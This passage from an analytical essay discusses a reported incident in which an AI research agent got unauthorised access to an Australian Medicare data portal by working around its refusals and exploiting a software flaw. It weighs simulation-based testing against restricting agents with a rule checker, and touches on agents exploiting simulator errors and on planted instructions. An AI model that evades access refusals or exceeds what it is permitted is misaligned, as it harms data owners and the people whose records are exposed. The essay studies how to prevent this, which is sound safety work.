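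OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response.

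### What a model would have had to contain

A model would have had to include the flaw in the portal's software to predict the whole breach. The agency that ran the portal apparently didn't know about the flaw, and didn't confirm it until 15 September, even after receiving OpenAI's email.

A simulator like Qwen-AgentWorld probably wouldn't have contained the flaw either. It was on the server before the agent arrived, and AgentWorldBench accepts any plausible answer about such existing details. A simulator loses no points for giving the wrong version number for a program, even though the version often determines whether a particular break-in works. A simulated portal could have returned a believable refusal, and the agent would have looked safe.

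But OpenAI could have had a useful warning with much less, because it could test the agent's policy whenever it liked. It needed to know what the agent does when a website refuses a request. A tester could build a dummy portal with a deliberate weakness and see whether the agent exploits it. A controllable simulator suits this test because the tester can set it to refuse ordinary requests and let an improper one succeed. The test would reveal a tendency to get around refusals, and the tester wouldn't have to predict anything about the real portal. The test could still miss this tendency if the agent behaved differently in a simulation.

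A cautious modeller can also assume that any server may have an unknown flaw, just as the hospital's inspector always assumed that somebody might be behind the door. The agent would then have to stop at every refusal and send only ordinary requests. It would also need to know which data the owner means to publish, and the server's behaviour doesn't settle that, because a server can return a file that the owner meant to keep private.

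The breach strongly supports part of the original worry. By acting in a real environment, an agent found a flaw that neither its developer nor the owner had in any model, and the owner heard about it nearly 12 weeks later. But the people responsible could have prevented the breach without knowing about the flaw if they had known how the agent treats refusals or had limited what it could send.

### Better simulation or a smaller environment

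Better simulators would let developers train and test agents where real trials are too risky. Zuo and colleagues give the example of professional software in which an action can't be reversed. They also generated 4,000 simulated environments for everyday digital work, such as scheduling and sorting email. Practice in these environments raised an agent's score on one real benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0, while practice with an ordinary language model as the simulator gave no gain. However, an agent may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, a problem called model exploitation. Testing the trained agent on real software, as the team did, can reveal that its skills don't carry over, but it can't reliably find rare and harmful actions.

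The alternative is to limit the environment to what people can write down. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proposes that a human expert first describe a field of work, including its objects, processes and rules. Each agent sees only the part of the records it needs and must submit any change to a central checker. The checker accepts the change only if every rule still holds, and it records each decision in a permanent log.

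Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 while the other proposes to spend $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but agents acting separately may overspend by $5,000. The checker receives both proposals and rejects the second. Sterling proves that the stated rules hold whatever the agents propose, even if an agent is mistaken or has read instructions planted by an attacker.

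The proof doesn't cover bugs in the surrounding software or badly written rules, which the checker will enforce as strictly as good ones. Sterling's two worked examples, medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws, are also fields where people already follow documented procedures.

A simple version of this would not have stopped the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had only listed the portal as an approved website, the agent could still have got in, because it sent its instructions through the public reporting interface. The checker would have needed a description of a valid request, for example a medicine, a state and a year chosen from fixed lists, and would have had to refuse everything else. That description is a model of a web form, which is far easier to write than a model of the server behind it. Services Australia could also have removed the flaw, and formally verified software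 of the kind ARIA now funds is meant to rule out many such flaws.

But a research agent is useful largely because it finds sources that nobody has listed, and no one can describe every form on the internet in advance. A compromise would be to let the agent read freely from a stored copy of public pages and have a checker review anything it tries to send to a live server. The agent would sometimes work with old figures, but it could no longer get into a portal by trying different requests. I think restriction is the better choice for agents that can reach other people's systems, and simulation can help us learn how an agent behaves before anyone loosens the limits.

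### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

Agents may also be less capable in messy environments than their benchmark scores imply. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

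Training by trial and error helps explain the gap, because each attempt needs a score. A program can check thousands of software repairs overnight, but nobody can grade thousands of research papers that quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on correctness.

This suggests that agents improve most slowly in the places that are hardest to model, which is somewhat reassuring. But simulators have the same difficulty. A program can check a predicted command-line result exactly, while a predicted page of search results needs a judge, and flattery could raise the scores given by the judge in Qwen-AgentWorld's training. Where success is hard to define, both the agents and the models of their environment improve more slowly, so neither clearly gains on the other.

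Many open-ended tasks also contain steps that are easy to check. For example, research on medical spending has no single right answer, but an attempt to get past an access block either works or doesn't. An agent can become very good at such a step while remaining poor at judging whether to take it. So an agent's weakness at open-ended work does little to prevent it from causing harm while attempting it.

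The gap may not last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, but its tasks have exact scores, so the rise is weak evidence of progress on work that only experts can judge.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. For a data portal, resilience means finding and fixing flaws, watching for unusual requests and reading security warnings promptly. An agency can do all of this without a model of the agents that might access the portal, and the same measures also protect against human intruders.
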